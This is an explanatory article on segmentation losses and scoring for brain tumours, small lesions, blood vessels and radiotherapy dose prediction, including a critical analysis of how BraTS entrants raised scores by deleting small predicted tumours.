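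Missing small enhancing tumours is a practical problem because they appear in a considerable share of follow-up scans. *Evaluation of the HD-GLIO Deep Learning Algorithm for Brain Tumour Segmentation* compared a network with radiologists on 66 scans taken after surgery. The median Dice score was 0.86 for enhancing tumours larger than 1 ml, but only 0.40 across all scans with enhancing tumour.

### Fitting the loss to the score

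The default nnU-Net learns the three tissue labels, but Isensee and colleagues changed it to learn the three scored regions. The change matters when a voxel is certainly in the tumour core but could equally well be enhancing tumour or necrosis. A network trained on labels has to divide its probability between the two tissues, and the loss penalises it for the uncertainty. Training on regions gives each region its own yes-or-no output, so the network can assign the core a probability near 1 and the enhancing tumour 0.5.

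They also tried a different way of computing the soft Dice loss. The usual version computes a score for each scan in a training batch and averages the scores. Their "batch Dice" computes one score from all the voxels in the batch, as if they came from one large scan. Suppose the network finds 9,000 of the 10,000 enhancing tumour voxels in one scan and none of the 10 in another, with no false alarms in either. Finding those 10 voxels would raise the usual average by 0.5, from 0.47 to 0.97, but would raise the batch Dice by only 0.0006.

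Isensee and colleagues wanted this effect because the reference labels for tiny areas can be wrong, and the usual loss then causes a large correction to the network in the wrong direction. But batch Dice also weakens the correction when the label marks a real small tumour.

### Why deleting tumour raised the score

The third change took place after training. Some patients have no enhancing tumour, and if the network also marks none, the Dice score is zero divided by zero. BraTS scored these cases as perfect, with a Dice score of 1 and an HD95 of 0. If the network marked even one voxel as enhancing tumour in a patient who had none, BraTS assigned the worst possible values, a Dice score of 0 and an HD95 of 373.13.

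Suppose a patient has no enhancing tumour, but an entrant's network labels 40 voxels of a blood vessel as enhancing tumour. The entrant shares last place on both enhancing-tumour measures. If software relabels those voxels as necrosis, the entrant shares first place on both. The entrant's other four ranks for this patient stay the same, because the tumour core and the whole tumour include both necrosis and enhancing tumour.

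Isensee and colleagues therefore deleted all predicted enhancing tumour from a scan whenever its volume fell below a threshold, which they chose to give the best results on the training patients. This rule also deletes real tumours, but it can raise the score even when they make up most of the deleted areas. Suppose ten patients each have a small predicted area. Four have no enhancing tumour, and the other six have a small one that the network outlines with a Dice score of 0.5.

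| | Four patients without enhancing tumour | Six patients with it | Average Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the small areas | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Delete them | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

In general, if the network's average Dice score on the real small tumours is d, deletion raises the mean whenever the share of false areas exceeds d/(1 + d), which is 44% for a d of 0.8 and 29% for a d of 0.4. Deletion therefore raises the mean more when the network is worse at outlining small tumours.

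### What each step contributed

Isensee and colleagues tested their changes on 125 validation patients. They rebuilt the BraTS ranking to compare their own networks, since the average Dice score does not decide the winner. These are the results as they added one change at a time, with Dice scores in percent:

| Network | Enhancing tumour Dice | Mean Dice, three regions | Ranking score (lower is better) |
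|---|---|---|---|
| Default nnU-Net | 77.67 | 84.18 | 0.408 |
| Batches of five scans instead of two | 76.64 | 83.76 | 0.424 |
| Training on the scored regions | 77.65 | 84.13 | 0.401 |
| Stronger variation of training images | 78.67 | 84.73 | 0.365 |
| Batch normalisation | 79.32 | 85.20 | 0.358 |
| Batch Dice | 79.99 | 85.11 | 0.349 |

Training on regions improved the ranking score on both the validation and the training patients. The evidence for batch Dice is weaker. Three pairs of networks differed only in whether they used it, and on the validation patients it improved the ranking score in one pair and worsened it in the other two. The largest gain in the table came from varying the training images, which is unrelated to the loss.

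Every network in the table includes the deletion step, so the table cannot show its effect. In *No New-Net*, Isensee, Kickingereder and colleagues (2018) measured it for an earlier BraTS entry. Deletion raised the Dice score for enhancing tumour from 75.94% to 78.68% on 285 patients, while training on regions had raised it only from 73.43% to 73.81%. The deletion figure is probably a little optimistic, because they tuned the threshold on the same patients. Even so, deletion raised the score about seven times as much as the change to the loss did, without changing what the network had learned.

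The 2020 entry combined 25 networks and won with test Dice scores of 88.95% for whole tumour, 85.06% for tumour core and 82.03% for enhancing tumour. One of the validation scans that Isensee and colleagues display received a Dice score of 0 for enhancing tumour because the deletion step had removed the tumour that the network found. They note that detecting small enhancing tumours could be critical in a clinic and recommend omitting the step in clinical use.

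### Radiologists' ratings of the outlines

Another way to choose a target is to ask the people who would use the outlines. In the 2021 experiment, 15 radiologists gave higher star ratings to glioma outlines drawn by networks than to the BraTS reference labels. *Deep neural network to locate and segment brain tumors* similarly describes a network that outperformed the technicians who had drawn its training data. Networks may do better because human annotators make random slips, which a network averages out when it learns from many patients.

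This is a problem with any score that measures agreement with the reference labels. A network with a perfect Dice score would reproduce the labels exactly, and these radiologists would have rated its outlines lower than an imperfect network's.

Common metrics and losses correlated moderately with the ratings for the whole tumour, but only weakly for the tumour core and the enhancing tumour. A later experiment involved eight specialists and 60 scans taken after surgery. Each specialist graded 30 outlines from 1 (unacceptable) to 4 (acceptable without changes). Kendall's tau between the Dice score and the average grade was 0.23, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, the outline with the better Dice score also had the better grade in about 62% of pairs. For HD95, tau was 0.51, or about 75% of pairs.

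### Turning ratings into a loss

A star rating has no gradient, so the 2021 group built a surrogate from existing losses. They first grouped the losses by how similarly they responded to the same outlines, and then combined losses from different groups so that each would add information. A statistical model estimated how well each combination predicted the ratings, using 72 average ratings from 24 patients. It also allowed for some patients being harder to outline and some methods being better overall. For the simplest combination, the result was

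stars ≈ 4.07 − 0.46 · CE − 0.75 · GD

where CE is the cross-entropy and GD is the generalised Dice loss, a variant of soft Dice that adjusts for the size of each structure. The group used the two coefficients as weights, so the new loss was 0.46 · CE + 0.75 · GD, and lowering it should raise the predicted rating.

These two losses explained 39% of the variation in ratings. For the enhancing tumour alone, the best available loss explained only 11%. The group built three more candidates, one of which gave the tumour core and the enhancing tumour five times the weight of the whole tumour. That candidate avoided the equal weighting in BraTS, but it put more weight on the enhancing tumour, where the surrogate was least accurate.

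They then trained nnU-Net with each of the four losses and compared the results with those from the default loss. The p-values for the differences in Dice score ranged from 0.02 to 0.15, all above the 0.0125 threshold set by a standard correction for four comparisons. Three senior radiologists, with three to eleven years of experience, rated the new outlines for 50 patients alongside those from the default loss and the reference labels. They saw hardly any difference between the networks, and again rated the reference labels lowest.

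The new losses may have been too similar to the default, which is also a Dice loss plus cross-entropy. The group suggests that their findings might explain why the default works so well. The ratings were also limited to finished outlines, few of which were poor. A formula can predict which of these outlines radiologists prefer without being useful for training a network to draw better ones.

### Ratings as a stand-in for usefulness

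Even if the new loss had raised the ratings, patients would not necessarily have benefited. The three radiologists saw only one slice per patient, through the centre of the tumour. A small separate spot of enhancing tumour would usually lie outside that slice, so nnU-Net's deletion step could have removed it without affecting the rating. Radiologists in the first experiment often explained their ratings by how well an outline traced the contours, but a neater contour may look better without changing an operation or a measurement of growth.

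Experts also disagree about what makes an outline good. In the experiment with 60 scans, agreement among the specialists was 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Specialists who graded the same scan twice were much more consistent with themselves. The specialists disagreed partly because they drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable in different places. A loss trained on their average grade might reflect a standard that none of them holds, and it would not account for whether the outline is for surgery, radiotherapy or a drug trial.

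The time an expert spends correcting an outline is a closer measure of how useful the outline is in care, because it reflects the work that the network saves or creates. Researchers seldom measure it. Of 180 papers on brain tumour networks from 2017 to 2022, five included any assessment by clinical experts, and three of those measured correction or interaction time. Correction time can also understate a network's errors, because a doctor who doesn't notice that a tumour is missing from the outline spends no time adding it.

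### How BraTS scoring has changed

In 2023 the organisers Saluja, Rudie and Baid announced that BraTS would score each lesion separately, because the old measures favoured large lesions. Every missed or false lesion now counted as a Dice score of 0 in the patient's average. If a network outlines a large lesion with a Dice score of 0.9 and misses two small ones, the patient's score is 0.3, whereas the old score would have stayed near 0.9. Losses that count lesions are designed to apply the same idea during training.

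The new rules still rewarded entrants for deleting very small predictions. For gliomas, BraTS ignored real lesions smaller than 50 voxels but penalised false ones of any size. In 2024 BraTS lowered the cut-off for enhancing tumour to 10 mm³ and reduced the penalty for small false lesions. It also began scoring outlines of the cavity left by surgery in glioma patients.

By 2025 the glioma contest had replaced HD95 with a surface score that measured how much of the predicted and reference boundaries lay within 1 mm of each other. *A Simple yet Effective Framework for Pre-treatment and Post-treatment Glioma Segmentation* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-place entry, which used losses designed for the new measures. One of these losses raised the lesion-wise Dice score for enhancing tumour from 0.801 to 0.817 on the official pre-treatment validation scans, but it did not beat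 the default loss on the team's own held-out pre-treatment scans.

Empty regions also caused problems in training. Scans from before surgery have no cavity, and when Qu and colleagues trained on scans from before and after treatment together, the same loss did worse than the default. Its mean lesion-wise Dice score on post-treatment scans was about 0.62, compared with 0.71 for the default. A revised loss that treated empty regions separately scored 0.75, but it also differed in other ways.

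Some BraTS contests score individual lesions, but a 2026 contest on several tumour types uses the ordinary Dice score and a surface score for the original three regions. Kirscher, Metzger and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing nnU-Net Generalization across Brain Tumor Populations in BraTS-GoAT 2026* that the worst tenth of their outlines came from patients with a median of 1.04 ml of enhancing tumour, compared with 18.66 ml for the rest. They excluded patients with undefined scores from this analysis. Trying different thresholds for deleting small areas did not improve their results.

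The 2026 contest on brain metastases, cancers that have spread to the brain from elsewhere, scores each lesion and skips any region that is absent from the reference label. This removes the reward that nnU-Net benefited from in 2020, but false lesions still lower the score for patients who have real ones. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Pre- and Post-Treatment Brain Metastases Segmentation Using nnU-Net with Post-Processing*, tested a clean-up step that deletes very small areas and fragments detached from the tumour. It raised the mean lesion-wise Dice score from 0.555 to 0.619 on 1,296 patients, but for small enhancing lesions it lowered the F1 score, which counts both missed and false lesions, from 0.360 to 0.277.

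## Small lesions and broken vessels

Some errors take up very few voxels but matter greatly to the patient. A missed speck on a brain scan can be a new metastasis, and a one-voxel gap in an outline can cut a blood vessel in two. Neither error changes the default loss much, so researchers have built losses that score each lesion separately or follow the centreline of a vessel. Several of these losses produce models that find more lesions or leave fewer gaps than models trained with the default loss, though often with more errors of other kinds. The researchers have tested their losses against reference labels but have not tested how they affect decisions about patients.

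### Counting lesions instead of voxels

A scan might have ten lesions, one of 10,000 voxels and nine of 10 voxels each. A network that outlines the large lesion perfectly but misses the other nine would have a Dice score of 2 × 10,000/(10,000 + 10,090), or 0.996. Finding one of the small lesions would raise the score by only 0.0005.

Lesion-wise metrics give a very different result. Software groups the marked voxels into connected components, which are sets of touching voxels (usually including diagonal contact), and then matches the predicted components with those in the reference label. The network's one detection is real, so its precision is 1, but its recall (sensitivity) is only 0.1, and its F1 score is 0.18.

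These numbers depend on what counts as a match. Some researchers accept an overlap of a single voxel, while others require the shared voxels to make up more than a tenth of all the voxels in the two components combined. Under the stricter rule, some poorly outlined lesions count as misses.

In *blob loss*, Kofler, Shit and colleagues (2022) point out that a single new lesion can change a multiple sclerosis patient's treatment. They also show two outlines that differ by a whole lesion but still have a Dice score of 0.98 with each other.

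### Dividing the scan among its lesions

Kofler and colleagues proposed blob loss to give every lesion equal weight. It computes an ordinary loss, such as soft Dice, for each lesion in turn, keeping the whole background but leaving out the voxels of all other lesions, and then averages the results. In the example, the large lesion has a loss of 0 and each missed lesion has a loss of 1, so the average is 0.9, compared with 0.004 for soft Dice on the whole scan. The final loss combines this average with the ordinary whole-scan loss, and it worked best when the whole-scan loss had twice the weight of the average.

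The calculation for each lesion must ignore the other lesions. Otherwise, it would count correct marks on those lesions as false alarms. When Kofler and colleagues left this step out, the F1 score on their multiple sclerosis scans fell from 0.81 to 0.30.

*Learning to Look Closer* (Bouteille, Jaus and colleagues, 2025) divides the scan into regions by assigning each voxel to the nearest real lesion. Its loss, CC-DiceCE, computes the default loss, DiceCE, within each region, averages the results, and adds DiceCE for the whole scan with equal weight. The nine missed lesions again give an average soft Dice loss of 0.9.

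The two methods differ in how they treat false detections. If the network finds all ten lesions but also marks a healthy spot of 10 voxels, blob loss counts the spot against every lesion, because each lesion's calculation includes the background. The Dice score of each small lesion falls from 1 to 0.67, and the average loss is 0.30. In CC-DiceCE, the spot affects only the region it lies in. If that region belongs to a small lesion, the average soft Dice loss is 0.033. If it belongs to the large lesion, the average is 0.00005, because 10 extra voxels hardly change the overlap for a lesion of 10,000.

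UnionCE gives false detections regions of their own. Bouteille, Jonske and colleagues (2026), in *UnionCE*, describe the calculation, which works as follows:

1. Threshold the network's probabilities to get a provisional outline. The cut-off is 25% below the one that would suit the final outline, so that doubtful spots are included.
2. Combine this outline with the reference label and find the connected components of the result. A component can be a missed lesion, a false detection, or a lesion together with the prediction that overlaps it.
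3. Assign every voxel to the nearest component.
4. Add up the cross-entropy in each region and divide by the size of the missed lesion or false detection. If the region contains both real and predicted lesion, divide by the smaller of the two.
5. Average over the regions and add ordinary cross-entropy for the whole scan.

A confident false detection of 10 voxels therefore adds about as much to the loss as one of 1,000 voxels, and about as much as a missed lesion of either size.

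### What the gradients show

Training responds to gradients, so the size of the loss tells only part of the story. Bouteille and colleagues derived the total gradient that each loss sends to a missed lesion or a false detection when everything else in the scan is correct. Let r be the network's confidence in its mistake, T the number of lesion voxels in the scan, and N the number of lesions. For a missed lesion of s voxels, the total is

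Whole-scan soft Dice: 2Ts/(2T − rs)²

Blob loss and CC-DiceCE, soft Dice part: 2/(N(2 − r)²)

The size of the lesion has disappeared from the second formula, which is what the designers of both losses wanted. For a false detection of f voxels in the region of a lesion with s voxels, the corresponding total for CC-DiceCE is

(f/N) · 2s/(2s + rf)²

For small false detections, this total shrinks as the neighbouring lesion grows. Blob loss sums the same expression over all lesions in the scan.

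The table applies the formulas to the ten lesions, with r = 0.9. Each row is scaled so that the gradient for missing one 10-voxel lesion is 1. The values cover the soft Dice part of the first three losses and the regional part of UnionCE.

| Loss | Missing the 10,000-voxel lesion | False 10-voxel spot near the large lesion | False 10-voxel spot near a small lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-scan soft Dice | 3,300 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
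| Blob loss | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| CC-DiceCE | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.14 |
| UnionCE | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under CC-DiceCE, marking a doubtful spot near a large lesion adds almost nothing to the loss if the spot is false and lowers it greatly if the spot is real. Blob loss corrects the false spot strongly here because the scan contains nine small lesions. The strength of the correction depends on the other lesions, though there is no clinical reason that it should. In an example from Bouteille and colleagues, a false detection of 50 voxels has a total gradient of 0.174 when the scan's only lesion has 100 voxels. Adding a second, correctly outlined lesion of 20 voxels anywhere in the scan raises the total to 0.243, and adding one of 2,000 voxels instead lowers it to 0.093.

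UnionCE uses cross-entropy because soft Dice corrects confident mistakes poorly and gives no gradient in a region without a real lesion. Both weaknesses matter more in small regions. When the researchers put DiceCE back into UnionCE's regions, precision on brain metastases fell from 83.5% to 63.6%, while recall rose from 77.1% to 80.9%. Adding a smoothing constant to the soft Dice formula restored most of the precision but cut recall to 74.2%, below UnionCE's.

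The researchers describe the gradient analysis as directional, since training also depends on the network, the optimiser and the choice of image blocks. But the analysis predicts the pattern of errors in their experiments fairly well.

### More lesions found, more false alarms

Bouteille and colleagues compared the losses in nnU-Net on five datasets, ranging from 72 scans for microbleeds (tiny traces of old bleeding in the brain) to 1,611 PET/CT scans for tumours throughout the body. They trained a U-Net and a transformer, a newer type of network, with five-fold cross-validation. Each cell below gives the U-Net result first, then the transformer result. The first four columns of numbers show lesion-wise F1 scores in percent, and the last shows the change in the ordinary Dice score in percentage points.

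| Target | DiceCE | Blob loss | CC-DiceCE | UnionCE | Dice score, UnionCE minus DiceCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, PET/CT | 55.2 / 55.6 | 53.0 / 56.3 | 48.5 / 54.7 | 62.8 / 61.2 | +2.5 / −0.7 |
| Stroke lesions, MRI | 59.2 / 60.3 | 57.1 / 58.7 | 36.8 / 51.1 | 62.4 / 61.9 | −1.1 / −2.1 |
| Brain metastases, MRI | 74.1 / 74.5 | 74.2 / 74.0 | 70.0 / 74.3 | 77.4 / 76.9 | +1.3 / −0.2 |
| Liver tumours, CT | 58.2 / 64.6 | 58.5 / 65.9 | 57.7 / 66.2 | 69.3 / 66.4 | +3.3 / −2.7 |
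| Microbleeds, MRI | 56.5 / 46.4 | 54.8 / 46.6 | 58.6 / 49.4 | 57.6 / 56.9 | +0.1 / +8.6 |

UnionCE had the best F1 score in nine of the ten settings. On average it scored 4.8 points higher than DiceCE and 8.6 points higher than CC-DiceCE. CC-DiceCE found more lesions than DiceCE, raising recall by about 5 points but lowering precision by about 9. The worst case was the U-Net on stroke lesions, where recall rose from 65.6% to 70.6% and precision fell from 65.4% to 31.2%.

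The gains from UnionCE varied with the lesion type and the network. For liver tumours, F1 rose by 11 points with the U-Net and by less than 2 with the transformer, while for microbleeds the transformer gained more. UnionCE also lowered the ordinary Dice score in five of the ten settings. A hospital that mainly needs tumour volumes might reasonably prefer DiceCE in those cases.

Part of UnionCE's advantage comes from its threshold, which was chosen separately for each scan, whereas the networks trained with other losses used the standard 0.5. With the U-Net, UnionCE's average F1 advantage over DiceCE would shrink from 5.3 points to 1.2 if it also used 0.5. Giving DiceCE the adaptive threshold hardly changed its average F1 score, so the better results seem to require both the new loss and the new threshold.

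The adaptive threshold is not enough by itself. Plain cross-entropy with the same threshold had a lower F1 score than DiceCE on three of the five datasets. But on microbleeds it scored 62.7%, higher than the score of any loss in the table. Microbleeds within one patient are usually similar in size, so a lesion-based loss may have little imbalance to correct.

Bouteille and colleagues also tested whether deleting small predicted areas, as in the BraTS entries, could replace the new loss. This filtering improved the F1 scores of the other three losses, especially CC-DiceCE, but none of them matched unfiltered UnionCE on any dataset. The researchers advise against such filters, which they consider close to gaming the metric. UnionCE added only about 2% to training time.

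nnDetection, a specialised detection program, is a harder comparison because it predicts boxes around lesions instead of outlines. UnionCE did better on the PET/CT tumours and brain metastases and was within about a point of nnDetection on the other three datasets, even though the researchers had tuned nnDetection on the test cases. But nnDetection marked fewer false lesions on scans that had no lesions. For brain metastases, it marked 0.5 per scan, while UnionCE marked 1.1. That difference would matter in a clinic where most scans are normal.

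### Earlier results for the same losses

The 2025 paper that introduced CC-DiceCE reported more favourable results. Bouteille and colleagues tested the loss on five brain MRI datasets and found that it raised recall on four, usually with little change in precision. For lacunes, small cavities left by old strokes, recall and precision both rose by about 5 points. Recall also rose for larger lesions, which suggests that the benefit is not limited to tiny ones.

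The exception was the BraTS glioma data, where recall rose from 0.45 to 0.53 but precision fell from 0.77 to 0.05, so about nineteen in twenty detections were false. The Dice score was 0.917 with either loss. Bouteille and colleagues explain that a glioma often forms one large component with small fragments nearby, some of them labelling artefacts. Missing a fragment adds as much to the loss as missing the tumour, whereas false spots around the tumour add almost nothing. The third row of the gradient table shows this case.

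In both papers, CC-DiceCE improved the U-Net's precision and recall on microbleeds compared with DiceCE. When there is no large lesion nearby, a false positive always falls in the region of a small lesion and receives a noticeable penalty. CC-DiceCE therefore seems safest when all the lesions in a scan are small.

Blob loss has a weaker record. Kofler and colleagues introduced it to help find small lesions, and they reported that it raised the F1 score for multiple sclerosis lesions from 0.76 to 0.81. But the gain came from precision, which rose from 0.71 to 0.83, while recall fell from 0.85 to 0.82. Their scans had about 26 lesions each, and each one adds to the penalty for a false detection. Their baseline was soft Dice alone. Against the stronger default, blob loss lowered the F1 score on four of the five datasets in the 2025 tests, and by half a point on average in the 2026 tests.

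Lesion-based losses also give more weight to labelling mistakes. A stray mark of three voxels in the reference label counts as much as any other lesion, which is the problem that batch Dice was meant to reduce. Experts also miss small lesions. In one microscopy dataset that Kofler and colleagues used, annotators had at first missed 29% of the tiny metastases. If a network finds a lesion that the annotators missed, the loss penalises it in training and its precision score drops in testing. Bouteille and colleagues list the effect of label errors on UnionCE as an open question.

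Equal weighting is more complicated when a scan has several kinds of tissue. *Instance Awareness of Multi-class Semantic Segmentation Loss Functions* (2026) averages first over the components of each class and then over the classes. Enhancing tumour, with 1,739 components in the data, therefore has the same weight as surgical cavities, with 32. This prevents the common class from outweighing the rare one, but whether the two should have equal weight is a clinical question.

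### Following the centreline of a vessel

Blood vessels pose a different problem because they form a connected network. If a model leaves a one-voxel gap in a vessel 100 voxels long and equally thick throughout, the Dice score is still 0.995. In a blood flow simulation based on that outline, the vessel would be blocked.

Shit, Paetzold and colleagues (2020), in *clDice*, measure agreement along the skeleton, a thin line through the middle of each vessel. One part of the score is the share of the predicted skeleton that lies inside the reference outline. The other is the share of the reference skeleton that lies inside the predicted outline. They work like precision and recall, and clDice combines them in the same way as an F1 score:

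clDice = 2 · Tprec · Tsens/(Tprec + Tsens)

clDice counts a thin vessel as much as a thick one of the same length. Suppose a 2D image contains two vessels, each 100 pixels long, one 15 pixels wide and the other one pixel wide. If the network misses only the thin one, the Dice score is 0.97, but clDice is 0.67 because half the reference skeleton is missing.

Standard ways of finding a skeleton delete pixels one by one and have no useful gradient. Shit and colleagues replaced them with a "soft skeleton" built from two filters. The first replaces each value with the smallest value nearby, which strips a layer off the vessel. The second replaces each value with the largest value nearby, which adds a layer back. Applying the first and then the second restores a thick vessel but erases anything too thin to survive the first filter. Whatever disappears must be close to the centreline, so the program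 adds it to the skeleton. It then strips a layer off the original and applies both filters again. After two rounds, a vessel five pixels wide has shrunk to its one-pixel centre, which the program adds to the skeleton in the next round.

The filters also work on probabilities, so it is possible to calculate a gradient during training. The number of rounds must be at least the radius of the thickest vessel. The experiments used 5 to 25 rounds. Shit and colleagues gave the clDice part at most half the total weight and ordinary soft Dice the rest.

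On retinal photographs, one network's clDice score rose from 78.0% to 81.0% with the new loss, while its Dice score fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.8%. The average error in the number of separate pieces fell from 2.19 to 1.84. The results for three-dimensional scans of brain vessels were mixed. In one comparison, clDice rose from 90.2% to 93.3%, but the error in the number of pieces fell only slightly, from 2.34 to 2.28.

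The definition of clDice helps explain this. In the example of the 100-voxel vessel with a one-voxel gap, 99% of the reference skeleton is inside the prediction, so clDice is 0.995, the same as the Dice score. The measure corrects the bias towards thick vessels but doesn't count breaks. Shit and colleagues proved that two outlines have the same topology (the same pieces and loops) if clDice is exactly 1 for both the vessels and the background. The proof doesn't cover a score of 0.995, and in practice they trained with clDice on the vessels only.

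### A cheaper skeleton

*Cascaded multitask U-Net using topological loss for vessel segmentation and centerline extraction* (2023) found the soft skeleton too inaccurate for 3D vessels, and more exact methods took much longer to compute. Kirchhoff, Rokuss and colleagues (2024), in *Skeleton Recall Loss for Connectivity Conserving and Resource Efficient Segmentation*, avoided this problem by not computing the skeleton of the prediction. They extracted the skeleton of the reference label with standard software, widened it into a narrow tube, and rewarded the network for the share of the tube it covered. The tube doesn't change during training, so it needs no gradient.

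They added this term to nnU-Net's default loss and counted the error in the number of separate pieces:

| Structure | Default | With clDice | With Skeleton Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal vessels | 57.0 | 44.5 | 38.8 |
| Nerve canal in the jaw | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Brain arteries, one class | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Brain arteries, 13 classes | 0.14 | Out of memory | 0.15 |

Skeleton Recall increased training time by 8% on average, while clDice increased it by 88%. With 13 kinds of artery, clDice needed more memory than a 40 GB graphics processor had. Skeleton Recall handled all 13 and raised the Dice score from 85.4% to 86.6%, though the number of pieces was slightly less accurate.

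The new term measures only recall, so only the default loss penalizes marking too much, and that penalty may be too weak. When Kirchhoff and colleagues used a different network on the retinal vessels, the error in the number of pieces fell from 149 to 27, but the Dice score also fell, from 80.3% to 76.1%. A doctor measuring how narrow an artery has become needs an accurate width as well as an unbroken line.

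### Testing a measurement made from the outline

Szustakowski, Frank and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving instance continuity and length in segmentation through connectivity-aware loss computation*, tested a measurement that biologists make from the segmented outline. They studied the axon initial segment, the part of a nerve cell where electrical signals start. Its length changes with the cell's activity and in disease. In microscope images of mouse brains, the segment's image signal sometimes fades partway along, and a network then outputs two short segments instead of one long one.

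They tried two losses. Negative Centerline Loss is the share of the reference centreline that the prediction misses, so it is closely related to Skeleton Recall. Simplified Topology Loss applies cross-entropy a second time to missing regions that touch at least two pieces of the prediction, and to predicted pieces that match nothing.

The researchers compared the distributions of predicted and true lengths. The distance between the two was 55.5 with the default loss, 54.0 with clDice, 49.3 with Simplified Topology Loss and 42.9 with Negative Centerline Loss. But the Dice score fell from 0.826 with the default to 0.818 with Negative Centerline Loss. A team that chose its loss by Dice score would therefore have picked the default, which matched the true distribution of lengths least closely.

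Shrinking the images threefold in width and height before training had a much larger effect than changing the loss. It reduced the default's error in lengths from 141.4 to 55.5, probably because more of each segment then fits into one image block. With the smaller images, the new losses did not reduce the average number of pieces per segment, which was 1.04 with the default and 1.04 to 1.05 with them. Szustakowski and colleagues note that both losses mostly repaired breaks near the ends of segments and had more trouble with wide gaps in the middle.

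### Problems with measuring connectivity

Many papers on connectivity report Betti errors, which are differences in the number of pieces or holes between the prediction and the reference label. Betti errors don't measure where the pieces or holes are, so an outline that cuts one vessel in two and wrongly joins two others has the right number of pieces and a Betti error of zero.

The count also depends on technical choices. Two pixels that touch only at a corner are connected under one convention and separate under another, so a thin diagonal vessel can count as one piece or many. *Pitfalls of topology-aware image segmentation* (Berger, Lux and colleagues, 2024) lists a poor choice of convention among the pitfalls in testing these methods. *ContextLoss* (2025) describes an artefact of evaluating small patches of an image, as researchers often do. The edge of a patch can cut through a thickly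 drawn vessel in a way that creates a false error.

The clDice score has its own problems as a measure. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists it among the overlap metrics that large structures can dominate. A long artery has a long skeleton, so a short branch still has little effect on the score. A network trained on clDice can also be expected to score well on it.

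Small datasets make the comparisons harder to interpret. DRIVE, a widely used set of retinal photographs, has only 20 training images, and a loss can help there by compensating for the shortage of data without teaching the network anything about connectivity. Valverde, Koga and colleagues (2025), in *TopoMortar*, compared eight losses on DRIVE and on FIVES, another set of retinal photographs. All but one of the six losses designed for topology had a smaller error in the number of pieces than the default on DRIVE. On FIVES, most of that advantage disappeared:

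| Loss | DRIVE | FIVES |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 172 | 44 |
| clDice | 61 | 17 |
| TopoLoss | 68 | 43 |
| Skeleton Recall | 129 | 38 |
| Warping loss | 116 | 53 |

To separate these effects, Valverde and colleagues photographed brick walls and trained networks to outline the mortar. The task is easy, the labels are accurate, and the researchers could add difficulties one at a time, such as noisy labels or fewer images. They repeated every experiment with ten random starting points. clDice was the only loss that improved connectivity in most of the experiments, and Skeleton Recall did best with noisy labels. In their setup, training took 7.1 hours with Skeleton Recall, 3.1 with clDice and 2.3 with the default loss, so Skeleton Recall's speed seems to depend on whether a team computes the skeletons in advance.

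They also found that simpler methods often helped as much as a new loss. Varying the training images and retraining on the network's own predictions raised the default loss's results above those of most topology losses. *Disconnect to Connect* (2025) varies images to teach networks to join structures that appear disconnected, which improved results for clDice and Warping loss in 14 of 16 cases. *Towards High-Quality Image Segmentation* (2026) keeps the default loss but adds a penalty involving neighbouring pixels. On 13 datasets, this generally produced better connectivity than several specialised losses and added a few milliseconds to each training step.

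### Whether any of this changes a decision

None of these experiments tested a clinical decision. Kofler and colleagues cite the treatment of multiple sclerosis as a reason for using blob loss, but did not test whether neurologists would choose different drugs. Shit and colleagues warn that a missing vessel segment could look like a stroke or distort a simulation of blood flow, but did not run such a simulation or show the outlines to doctors. The lengths that Szustakowski and colleagues measured come closest to a practical use, in laboratory research on mice.

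The choice between the lesion-based losses shows why such a test would be useful. On brain metastases with the U-Net, CC-DiceCE had a recall of 79.6% and a precision of 68.5%, while UnionCE had 77.1% and 83.5%. If these averages applied to a group of patients with 100 metastases in total, CC-DiceCE would find about 80 of them along with about 37 false ones, and UnionCE about 77 along with about 15 false ones. Choosing CC-DiceCE would mean checking roughly 22 more false spots to find two or three more metastases.

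The F1 score favours UnionCE, but it doesn't measure what happens to a patient after a missed lesion or a false alarm. In 2025 Bouteille and colleagues suggested that false alarms may be the less serious mistake, since a radiologist can check and dismiss them. In 2026 the UnionCE paper stressed that they add to radiologists' work and can lead to unnecessary follow-up procedures. Both views are reasonable, and the better choice probably depends on the clinic. A team planning radiotherapy for every visible metastasis might accept the extra checking, while a busy service that reads mostly normal scans might not.

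A direct test would give radiologists the outlines from both networks and record which lesions they accept, how long they take, and whether the treatment plan changes. For vessels, researchers could run the same blood-flow simulation on the predicted and reference outlines and see whether the result crosses a treatment threshold.

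## Predicting radiotherapy dose

Buchner, Osuala and colleagues (2026) report in *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* that about half of cancer patients receive radiotherapy at some point. Planning a treatment can take hours or days, and researchers hope to shorten the work with networks that predict the dose a good plan would deliver. The usual loss compares the predicted dose with the dose in a past plan voxel by voxel, but doctors judge a plan by a few numbers for the tumour and each organ. Adding those numbers to the loss brought the predictions much closer to clinical plans on these measures, but made them slightly less accurate voxel by voxel. It is less clear whether this improves treatment, because another program still has to turn the prediction into a plan.

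### From scan to treatment plan

A doctor first outlines the tumour and the nearby organs on a CT scan. The target is the tumour plus a margin for invisible spread and errors in positioning the patient. A planner then looks for beam settings that give the target enough radiation and spare the organs, often adjusting the priorities many times.

A dose-prediction network learns from past plans. It takes the scan and the outlines and estimates the dose in every voxel, measured in grays (Gy). It does not output beam settings, and the predicted dose may be physically impossible to deliver. In a second step, called dose mimicking, an optimisation program searches for beam settings that produce a dose close to the prediction.

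Clinicians judge the result largely from dose-volume histograms. Each histogram is a curve showing what share of a structure's volume receives at least a given dose. A D-metric is the minimum dose received by the hottest part of a structure, where the size of that part is fixed. For example, D0.03cc is the minimum dose in the hottest 0.03 cm³, a region about 3 mm across. A hospital might require it to stay below 50 Gy in the spinal cord, where even a small overdose can do serious harm. A V-metric is the volume that receives at least a fixed dose. For example, V95% is the share of the target that receives at least 95% of the prescribed dose. If the prescription is 70 Gy and V95% must be at least 98%, no more than 2% of the target may receive less than 66.5 Gy.

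### What voxel losses miss

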